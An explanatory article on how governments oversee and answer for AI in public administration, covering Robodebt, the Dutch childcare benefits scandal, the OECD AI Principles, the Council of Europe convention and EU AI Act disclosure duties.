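# Oversight and accountability for AI in public administration: human control, traceability and algorithmic impact assessments

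## Why public bodies must be able to answer for automated decisions

Oversight and accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) in public administration cover the rules, records and institutions that make governments answer for the software they use. Public bodies use AI to sort applications, estimate risks, answer questions from the public and draft documents. Some of this work leads to administrative decisions, which affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a benefit or demanding repayment. If a decision is wrong, someone has to be able to find out how it was made, and someone has to correct it. Governments try to ensure this through human oversight of the software, records of individual decisions, public registers of the systems in use, impact assessments and outside review. The European Union, Canada and the United States have made some of these measures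 compulsory, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published principles on many of the same subjects.

### Fixed rules, risk scores, chatbots and agents

Much government AI does routine work. The examples in the OECD's *Governing with artificial intelligence* include Frida, a chatbot that helped Norwegians claim benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a system in Queensland that classifies land from satellite images. An error in a land map rarely causes anyone serious financial hardship. By 2023, according to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, 70% of the countries in its digital government survey had used AI to improve internal processes, while only 33% had used it to design or carry out policy.

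The word "AI" also covers very different kinds of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five groups according to what officials, auditors and citizens can do with them.

In the oldest group, programmers write the rules by hand, as they did for the platforms that check eligibility for public benefits in Florida and Texas. Scholars disagree about whether such software counts as AI. Its rules are open to inspection, but one badly coded rule affects everyone it applies to.

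Statistical systems derive their rules from past cases, and governments often use them to produce risk scores. Experts can read the rules in some of these systems. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability. An auditor can look up the weight of each factor. Rystrøm and colleagues call this kind of system a glass box and a deep neural network a black box. Even an expert cannot follow a deep neural network's path from input to score, so an auditor has to run test cases and examine the results.

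Generative models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce text on almost any subject. An outside company usually trains them, so the agency has little control over how they work. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agents, the newest group, carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as looking up records in several databases. Estonia is rebuilding its state chatbot, Bürokratt, to work this way.

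Findings about one kind of system may not hold for another. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support.

Any of the five kinds of software can either decide or advise. A system decides when its output takes legal effect without any person in between, and it advises when an official receives a score or a draft and then makes the decision. This distinction is less firm than it looks, partly because people tend to follow a machine's output (automation bias), and partly because an agency can attach immediate effects to a score that is officially only advice, as the Dutch tax authority did.

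### What it means to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or a whole agency, and a forum, such as a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Politicians use the word loosely, as praise, but a researcher can check Bovens's narrower meaning against the facts.

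If a welfare office stops someone's benefit and the person appeals, the office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The office must first explain what it did, on what evidence and under which rule. The tribunal must then be able to question that explanation. Finally, the tribunal rules, and its ruling must be able to lead to consequences. These can be formal, like a fine or an order to repay, or informal, like the end of a minister's career. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish anyone but can report to a parliament that does.

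Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some consider it enough for an actor to report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens holds that an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely supplying information.

He also separates accountability from transparency, which means making information about a system available to the people it affects or to the public. Publishing information helps an existing forum but does not create one, since nobody with authority may read it. Traceability and explainability are easy to confuse with transparency. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which data, system version, rules and people produced a particular output, though those records may never leave the agency. Explainability means that the agency can give the person affected reasons they can understand and dispute.

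An agency can have one of these without the others. It could publish the full code of a benefits calculator and still be unable to establish which wage figure went into one person's claim last March. Even perfect logs of a neural network might contain nothing that a claimant could dispute. Generative models readily produce explanations of their own output, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these can sound authoritative without reflecting the real basis of a decision.

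### Why the state is a special case

One reason to hold governments to a higher standard than companies when they automate decisions about people is that people cannot choose a different government agency. Someone turned down by one bank can try another, but there is only one tax authority. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data protection authority, made this point about the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax publisher Nextens reported that the regulator considered the tax authority's breaches especially bad because citizens have no choice about dealing with the government. The OECD likewise says governments have a greater duty of care than companies, especially in fields such as policing, immigration and welfare.

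Officials also need legal authority for what they do, and in most democracies administrative law obliges them to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected. A retailer can accept a fraud filter that is right nine times out of ten, but a welfare agency that uses one must still show that each person it demands money from owes it, and under which law.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview in full. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had already been comparing the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office for years. Before Robodebt,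 a mismatch only led a compliance officer to open the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers handled about 20,000 such files a year. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible.

The calculation was flawed. Australian law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the employer's figure covered a longer period, often the whole financial year. If a recipient did not respond, or could not explain the mismatch, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in that period.

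For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, then lose the job and live on benefits from January to June, truthfully declaring no earnings for those months. The software divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and gets an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Period | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Benefit |
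|---|---|---|---|
| July to December (13 fortnights) | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None |
| January to June (13 fortnights) | A$0 | A$1,000 | Full |

The person now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (round numbers, not the real rates). Earnings of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, which the department's 10% penalty raises to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates the earnings from July to December, but the person drew no benefit then, so this does not offset the false debt.

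Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year, but many people on benefits do not have a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

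To correct the figures, recipients had to document earnings from as long as five years before, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. Others logged in and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without being warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed, and the debt notices did not explain the sums.

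The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared, in one recipient's case, that averaged income data could not prove a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Counts of those affected vary with the definition. About 450,000 people joined the class action, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt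 Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the likely start of payments to people who chose an individual assessment.

Australian recipients had a forum where they could challenge a debt, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its members ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money. The department corrected those individual cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, which made them easier to ignore. The last link, consequences, was therefore missing. The department had explained itself and the tribunal had judged, yet nothing changed for most recipients, which makes Robodebt good evidence for Bovens's stricter definition.

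The Commonwealth Ombudsman's inquiry failed at an earlier stage, because officials gave it a false explanation of the scheme. In 2017 they told the Ombudsman, falsely, that the scheme had changed since the lawyers' warning, and the Ombudsman then reported that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. Ministers cited that report for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred to it and found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither for prosecution because it judged the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal case.

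Robodebt was a hand-coded system that didn't need machine learning, and a spreadsheet could do its central calculation. The rule was simple enough for the government's own lawyers to spot the problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore made recommendations about automation in general. It called for a clear route to review, plain-language descriptions of automated processes, business rules open to independent experts, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

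### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands the software was harder to understand. The state reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for the poorest households. It pays in advance and settles the final amount later, which leaves room for both honest mistakes and fraud. From 2013 the tax authority used what it called a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model gave each claimant a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that the claim was incorrect or fraudulent, as the journalist Eychenne describes in *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. It was partly self-learning, meaning it adjusted its scoring as new cases came in.

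One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores as a result, and called this racial profiling. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) had already examined this use of nationality in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). It judged the practice unlawful, because the tax authority could have managed with less intrusive data, and discriminatory, because nothing objectively justified the distinction.

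A high score immediately suspended a family's payments, before anyone had looked at the file, even though the model was officially only advisory. A civil servant then reviewed the application and decided what to do, but could not see which information had produced the score. Parents received requests for more evidence, and when they asked what was missing, the tax authority often did not answer. Leigh-Anne Jansen, one of the parents in Eychenne's account, sent in proof of her childcare payments in 2014. The office asked for further documents without specifying which, stopped the benefit, and demanded repayments of €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000 for different years.

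The authority could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the authority assumed without checking that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused repayment in instalments. Poorer families had received larger benefits, so they often owed more. Amnesty International describes evictions, unemployment, illness and divorce among the tens of thousands of parents affected. By mid-2021, 42,000 had come forward.

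How much of this the model caused is uncertain. Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) dates the wrongful stoppages from 2004 to 2019, so they began well before the model existed, and Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to it. Harsh recovery rules caused much of the damage. The model influenced who was subject to those rules, in a way that nobody handling the file could explain.

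An official who cannot see why a score is high cannot explain it to the parent, who then has nothing specific to contest. Outside scrutiny also suffered. When the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, first asked about nationality in July 2017, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office did not concede until April 2019 that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. The consequences included the cabinet's resignation in January 2021 and a €2.75 million fine for the tax authority that December. The data protection authority has continued to supervise the repair of the tax authority's automated selection, and it described the testing of the highest-risk tools during 2026 as essential.

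## What the OECD principles and similar frameworks ask of governments

The Dutch and Australian agencies broke ordinary data protection and social security laws, respectively. Governments have also agreed on standards written specifically for AI. The oldest intergovernmental standard is the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's council adopted it in May 2019, and G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from it the next month. Ministers revised it on 3 May 2024, largely because of generative AI. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed it, including the European Union.

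The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five principles for developing and using AI and five recommendations on national policy, such as investing in research. Principles 1.2 to 1.5 matter most for administrative decisions. They apply to "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life, from planning and data collection to monitoring and retirement, including organisations and individuals that "deploy or operate AI". A welfare agency that buys software is therefore an AI actor, as are the company that wrote it and, arguably, the caseworker who runs it. Claimants are only "stakeholders", a wider category that includes people affected by a system.

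Under the Recommendation, each actor is accountable according to its role, but the text does not specify how to divide the work between an agency and its supplier. Its definition of AI also leaves a gap, because it covers only a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Robodebt's averaging was simple division, which arguably involves no inference, so the principles might not have covered it.

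### The four principles and the 2024 changes

Under principle 1.2, AI actors should uphold democratic values, human rights and the law, including by protecting privacy and not discriminating. In 2024 ministers added that they should address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" (false information, whether or not it is spread to deceive) while respecting freedom of expression. The word "amplified" fits social media better than it fits an agency's own chatbot stating a rule that doesn't exist, as New York's did.

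Ministers also rewrote the clause on safeguards, replacing the 2019 text's example, "capacity for human determination", with "human agency and oversight". Safeguards should now also address use outside a system's intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or not. In its report on how governments had applied the 2019 text, the OECD (2024) explained that people can repurpose adaptable systems for tasks their designers never planned, exploit them maliciously or misuse them by mistake. The Dutch childcare model was officially advisory, yet its scores led to the suspension of payments, which looks like a use outside its intended purpose.

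Under Principle 1.3, on transparency, AI actors should help people understand what AI systems can and cannot do, and tell them when they are dealing with one. They should also give affected people plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, and give anyone harmed by the output enough information to challenge it.

In the 2019 text, the plain information about factors and logic was meant to give people a basis for a challenge. The revised text gives its purpose as understanding and requires actors to provide it only "where feasible and useful". The duty to make a challenge possible no longer specifies what the person must receive. The two OECD texts don't support Giardini and Fritz's (2024) description of this change, in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, as a move from understanding to challenging. For someone contesting a benefit decision, the new wording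 is in one respect weaker, because an agency could supply the appeal form and a general description of its model and claim that it had complied.

Principle 1.4 covers robustness, security and safety. Since 2024 it has also called for mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that "risk[s] causing undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD connected this addition to fears that humans might lose control of AI, a main topic of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In public agencies, the obstacle is often that officials choose not to stop a system they control. Officials could have switched Robodebt off at any time, but they kept it running after the tribunal had ruled against its method. A second addition to 1.4 calls for mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity", which the OECD associates with people's access to accurate, evidence-based and varied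 sources.

Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. It was a single sentence in 2019, but the 2024 revision moved two duties into it from principle 1.4. The first is traceability of "datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", so that someone can analyse the outputs and answer inquiries. The second is systematic risk management at every stage, now in co-operation with suppliers and users where appropriate. The OECD moved these duties because they apply to all the principles, not only to safety. Giardini and Fritz had matched 74 types of regulatory requirement around the world to the principles. When they adjusted for the revision, the share falling under accountability rose to 32%.

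Moving traceability from the safety heading to the accountability heading changed its purpose more than its content. Records that had helped engineers find faults now help an agency answer questions. But the clause does not expressly require a record of each decision about a person.

The OECD also means less by accountability than Bovens does. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes it as an expectation that organisations will ensure their systems work properly and demonstrate this, for example by keeping documentation or allowing audits "where justified". After a bad outcome, they should act to get a better one next time. The OECD distinguishes this from liability, which covers adverse legal consequences. The principle includes neither Bovens's forum with authority to question and judge nor consequences for the actor.

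### What the qualifiers leave open

The Recommendation qualifies nearly every duty. Safeguards, information and traceability should be "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of the art". Override mechanisms should exist "as appropriate", and mechanisms for information integrity "where technically feasible". It does not define these phrases or name anyone to decide what they mean.

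The wording of principle 1.3 could either allow or rule out the Dutch tax authority's silence about the reasons for a score. The authority could have argued that the state of the art offered no good way to explain a self-learning model. A parent could have replied that a model nobody can explain is never appropriate for stopping a family's income.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a text that covers both land maps and fraud scores across dozens of legal systems. The OECD argues that because the principles are non-binding, governments can adapt them to local conditions at a manageable pace. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both borrow their definition of an AI system from the principles.

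Monitoring is light. The OECD invites national contact points to report their AI policies twice a year. In 2024 it concluded that the evidence indicated progress on each of the five principles. That evidence was mostly examples and counts of policies, with 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions by January 2024. A national strategy and a funding programme each count as an initiative, so the total is of very little use for judging whether any agency handles cases differently.

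### UNESCO, the Council of Europe and binding rules

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in November 2021, is also non-binding but more specific in places. It rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, whereas the OECD principles rule out no particular use. It also states that people or legal entities must always be responsible for what an AI system does, and it calls on governments to set a procedure for ethical impact assessments, particularly by public authorities.

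The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law covers AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the Convention's obligations or take other suitable measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The Convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

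The remedy provisions in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence come closer to Bovens's model of accountability than anything in the OECD text. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, parties must ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. Parties must also set up a framework for managing risks and impacts, and the Council of Europe has developed a method for this called HUDERIA.

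The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet binding. By 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Signatories take on the treaty's obligations only by ratifying it. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states. The Convention would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

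Public bodies therefore get their enforceable duties from elsewhere, mainly from the EU's AI Act and from rules that national governments set for their own departments.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | Who checks or enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | No | Governments that endorse it, and all AI actors | No enforcer; the OECD surveys governments |
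| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | No | UNESCO member states | No enforcer; states report to UNESCO |
| Council of Europe Convention (2024) | Only once in force, and only on parties that ratify | Parties, for their public authorities and, in part, for companies | National oversight bodies; a conference of the parties reviews reports |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, in stages | Providers and deployers, including public bodies | National authorities; the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions |
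| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, within government | Federal departments | The Treasury Board and its Secretariat |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Yes, within the executive branch | Federal agencies, with some exceptions for defence and intelligence | The agencies' own AI officers and the White House budget office |

The Canadian and American rules are instructions from the centre of government to its own departments. The officials who enforce them belong to the same executive as the agencies they check, and may share the executive's interest in seeing a programme go ahead.

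### Enablers, guardrails and engagement

The OECD principles apply to both companies and governments. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains what they mean for public administration and sorts the measures into three groups. Its chapter *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* describes each group in detail.

Enablers are the resources an agency needs to use AI well: governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and outside partnerships. Some also support accountability. An agency without technical staff cannot question a supplier's account of its model, and a contract that gives the agency no right to test the software can prevent an audit years later.

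Guardrails limit and check what agencies do. They include laws, ethical guidelines, transparency rules, impact assessments, audits and oversight bodies. The OECD warns that non-binding rules may not be enough to prevent or remedy harm from AI in workplaces, and it advises governments to consider binding measures in important areas.

Engagement means involving citizens, civil servants and the people who use a service. In 2024, Belgium asked a representative group of 60 people for their views on AI. For accountability, contact with the users of a particular service is probably more valuable than a general panel. Robodebt's recipients were well placed to notice that the debts were wrong, because they knew when they had worked.

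The OECD recommends matching guardrails to a system's risk, which depends on how serious and likely the harm is, how many people the system affects, and whether they can avoid it. The Dutch childcare model would rank high on all three counts. Parents, for example, could avoid it only by giving up the benefit.

### How many governments have put guardrails in place

The OECD surveyed its members for the *Digital Government Outlook 2026*. Thirty-six countries took part, though not Germany or the United States, and most answers cover 2023 and 2024. The Outlook's chapter on AI, *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), reports that 35 of the 36 used AI somewhere in government. Every country had at least one guardrail, but general guidance was far more common than procedures that could stop or correct a system.

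| Measure | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, ethical principles or other soft rules | 30 |
| An oversight or advisory body for AI | 30 |
| Formal requirements, such as binding rules | 25 |
| Compulsory risk assessment before use | 14 |
| Internal review committees | 12 |
| Audits after a system enters use | 11 |
| A law or standard on algorithmic transparency | 11 |
| Citizen feedback or complaint mechanisms | 8 |
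| An accountability framework for misuse or errors of generative AI | 7 |
| An open register of algorithms | 6 |

Of the 30 countries with an oversight or advisory body, 27 had one that wrote guidelines or codes of conduct. Fewer had bodies that audited systems or enforced rules. In Bovens's terms, far fewer governments had a specialised forum to judge the actor than had a body to advise it. Courts, ombudsmen and general audit offices can still serve as forums.

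The figures come from governments' own answers, and a "yes" does not show how many systems a measure covers or whether agencies comply. The figures are also becoming outdated. Australia made impact assessments compulsory for certain uses in late 2025, and the OECD expects EU countries to improve as more of the AI Act takes effect.

### Whether guardrails cause harmful inaction

The OECD counts failure to adopt AI as a risk, alongside bias, technical failure and public resistance. It argues that a government that delays forgoes better and cheaper services, falls further behind companies, and may lose the expertise it needs to regulate them. It adds that officials who fear blame may avoid even a harmless project when rules are unclear or overlap. The OECD calls guardrails and their interpretation a potential "leading driver in risk aversion" and urges governments to remove guardrails that no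 longer serve their purpose. eolas Magazine reported a stronger version of the argument, that the risk of inaction may outweigh the risks of adoption.

An office that wants software to sort satellite images should not have to complete paperwork designed for a fraud-detection model. The OECD also sensibly notes that clear central guidance can reduce caution, because each team no longer has to interpret the law for itself.

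There is little evidence, though, that guardrails greatly slow adoption. To show that delay does more harm than good, a government would have to know what its AI achieves, and only 10 of the 36 countries reported measuring the impact of any use of AI in government. Half nevertheless said they based adoption decisions on evidence of potential savings. One figure the OECD cites for AI's promise, that 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom could be automated, is an Alan Turing Institute estimate of potential rather than a measured result. According to the same summary, most governments also lack ways to measure harms.

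AI adoption does not appear to have stalled either. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the survey, the share of countries using AI for internal processes rose from 70% to 86%, although the later edition covered a few more countries. Seven countries used AI in all four areas the OECD examined: internal processes, public services, policymaking and oversight. Three of them, Estonia, France and Korea, were also among the six with both a transparency standard and an open register. This does not prove that guardrails help adoption, since capable administrations may do more of both, but it makes it hard to believe that guardrails prevent it. The OECD names skills gaps as the most common obstacle, and looser audit rules would not close them.

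Critics of the inaction argument can also point to the cost of acting badly, as with Robodebt's refunds. The OECD acknowledges that a prominent failure can undermine confidence in other government systems, so a missing safeguard can also slow adoption. Delay usually does a little harm to many taxpayers and service users, and an agency can still launch the system the next year. A wrongful debt concentrates the harm on one household and can lead to losses, such as eviction, that a later refund does not undo.

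The OECD's warning therefore matters most for low-risk uses, which the OECD advises governments to start with. It is a poor reason to relax checks on systems that decide who receives money or who is investigated. Much depends on who classifies uses by risk, and under the US policy the agency that wants to use a system decides for itself whether it is "high-impact".

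## Safeguards against misinformation and misuse by public bodies

The OECD's 2024 wording covers both intentional and unintentional misuse, and the right safeguard depends on what happened. A government chatbot may give people false information about the law. Officials may publish a report that cites nonexistent books, or release a fake image to deceive people. Staff may also use a system for an unapproved purpose, which can do harm even if the software works perfectly.

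### Chatbots that give wrong answers

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners find city rules. The chatbot gave bad advice on tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also told businesses they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), Mayor Eric Adams's administration defended the chatbot and said it would improve.

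Developers usually start by limiting a chatbot's sources. The software searches a set of approved official pages, passes the relevant passages to the model, and instructs it to answer only from them and to link to them. If the search finds nothing useful, the chatbot should decline to answer and refer the person to staff. Before launch, people who know the law should test the chatbot with questions whose answers they have already verified, and they should repeat the test whenever the law or the model changes. After launch, someone needs the authority to correct an answer, block a topic or switch the chatbot off.

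Limiting a chatbot's sources reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because the model can misstate what a correct page says or make up missing information. New York announced at launch that its chatbot drew on more than 2,000 of the city's own business pages. Even a short test by someone who knew the rules would probably have exposed its error about the minimum wage, because the correct answer is a single number.

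After journalists reported the errors in 2024, the city improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The warning was honest, but it left the checking to business owners, who are the least able to do it. They consult the city because it makes the rules and can fine them. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had seen the danger. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) quotes him as saying "That can't happen to government" about an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds, which led to a lawsuit against the airline.

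The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. Then a member of the new mayor's transition team saw the press reports and proposed removing it to save money. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down because of a budget gap and the change of mayor, rather than under a rule limiting wrong answers.

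### Invented references in official documents

Generative models write references the same way they write other text, by predicting plausible words. A citation can therefore combine the names of a real scholar and publisher with a made-up title.

Between December 2024 and June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte examined the computer system behind an Australian scheme that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other requirements (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025). A welfare academic noticed many errors in the final report, and a journalist took them to the department. Paoli (2025) reported that the errors included non-existent research papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and that Deloitte would refund part of the report's US$290,000 price.

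In September 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report, describing the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte (2025) then apologised and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department, which had also accepted and published the report without catching the errors, replaced it again with further corrections in February 2026. Another Deloitte report, on health care in Newfoundland and Labrador, had the same fault, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Errors in Deloitte's Canadian Healthcare Report Spark Scrutiny* (2025). It had cost the province C$1.6 million.

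A named official opens every source to confirm that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it, since a model can invent sources or cite real ones for findings they do not contain. The official also compares each quotation with the original and signs off the text. If an error still gets through, the agency publishes a dated correction stating what has changed, or withdraws the document if the error undermines its argument.

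South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March and April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. Journalists then found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. Checking 20 of the 67 at random would have given about an 89% chance of finding at least one fake. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft 17 days after publication, which Scroll.in describes as the first time a government has withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations.

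Malatsi also promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Withdrawing a draft is comparatively easy because nobody's rights depend on it yet. The law firm Fasken expects South Africa's approach to AI to stay much the same, since the 2024 framework behind the draft remains in place (*The hallucinatory irony of it all*, 2026).

Specialist agencies publish faulty citations too. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* cites a count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also describes a May 2025 White House report on children's health that cited non-existent studies. Dozens of that report's footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations, so a text search would have shown that parts of the reference list needed checking.

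### Rules for civil servants in Canada, the UK and the US

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* tells civil servants to take responsibility for what the software produces and to make sure it is factual and lawful. They should also keep personal and protected information out of tools that are not secure enough for it, identify AI-generated content, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI tool.

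The British government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, is aimed more at teams that build and buy systems. One of its ten principles calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". For a document, this can mean having a person review the text before anyone uses it. Nobody can review a live chatbot's answers before users see them, so the department has to rely on thorough testing before launch and regular checks afterwards.

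The US memorandum M-25-21 leaves more to each agency. Issued in April 2025, it gave agencies 270 days to write their own policies on acceptable uses of generative AI, including safeguards and oversight. A tax agency and a weather service can therefore adopt rules suited to their work, but someone who moves between agencies may face different rules.

Officials would have caught the invented references if they had followed Canada's guide. But none of these documents can ensure that a hurried official checks 67 sources. That depends on whether managers allow time for checking and whether anyone asks to see the result.

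### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made some disclosure a legal duty since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how it affects public authorities. An authority that develops its own chatbot and runs it under its own name is a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed. An authority that uses AI under its own responsibility is a deployer, and an authority can be both.

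| Use of AI | Duty under Article 50 | Who has the duty | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or other interactive system | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Software that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that machines can detect it | Provider | Minor editing, such as spelling |
| Emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to it | Deployer | Some lawful police uses |
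| Deepfake (realistic fake image, audio or video) | Label it so that people notice | Deployer | A lighter duty for obvious art or satire |
| Published text on a matter of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated it | Deployer | Human review together with editorial responsibility |

Exceptions apply throughout for uses that the law authorises to fight crime. The guidelines mention an AI-generated police warning on social media about a terrorist threat.

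The duty to disclose AI-written text applies only to published text that is open to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers and is meant to inform them about something relevant to society, which includes public services and administration. Private correspondence and chatbot replies that only one user sees do not count as published. A ministry can therefore send someone an AI-drafted letter refusing a benefit without labelling it under this rule, although the Act separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For a chatbot like New York's, Article 50 would have required a notice that the user was dealing with AI and a machine-readable mark on the text, but neither would have made the answers correct.

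A published text needs no label if it meets two conditions. First, a person with relevant knowledge must have deliberately examined its substance, or an editor with power to change or reject it must have exercised real control. Fact-checking is the minimum, and a spelling check or quick approval is not enough. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, and the public must be able to find their contact details easily. The exception no longer applies if somebody uses AI to make substantial changes after sign-off.

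In one European Commission example, a weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media must label it. In another, a civil protection agency need not label a safety warning if an official has approved it and the agency takes responsibility for it. This exemption is a sensible incentive to check AI drafts, but readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled text was written by a person, drafted by AI and properly reviewed, or published in breach of the law.

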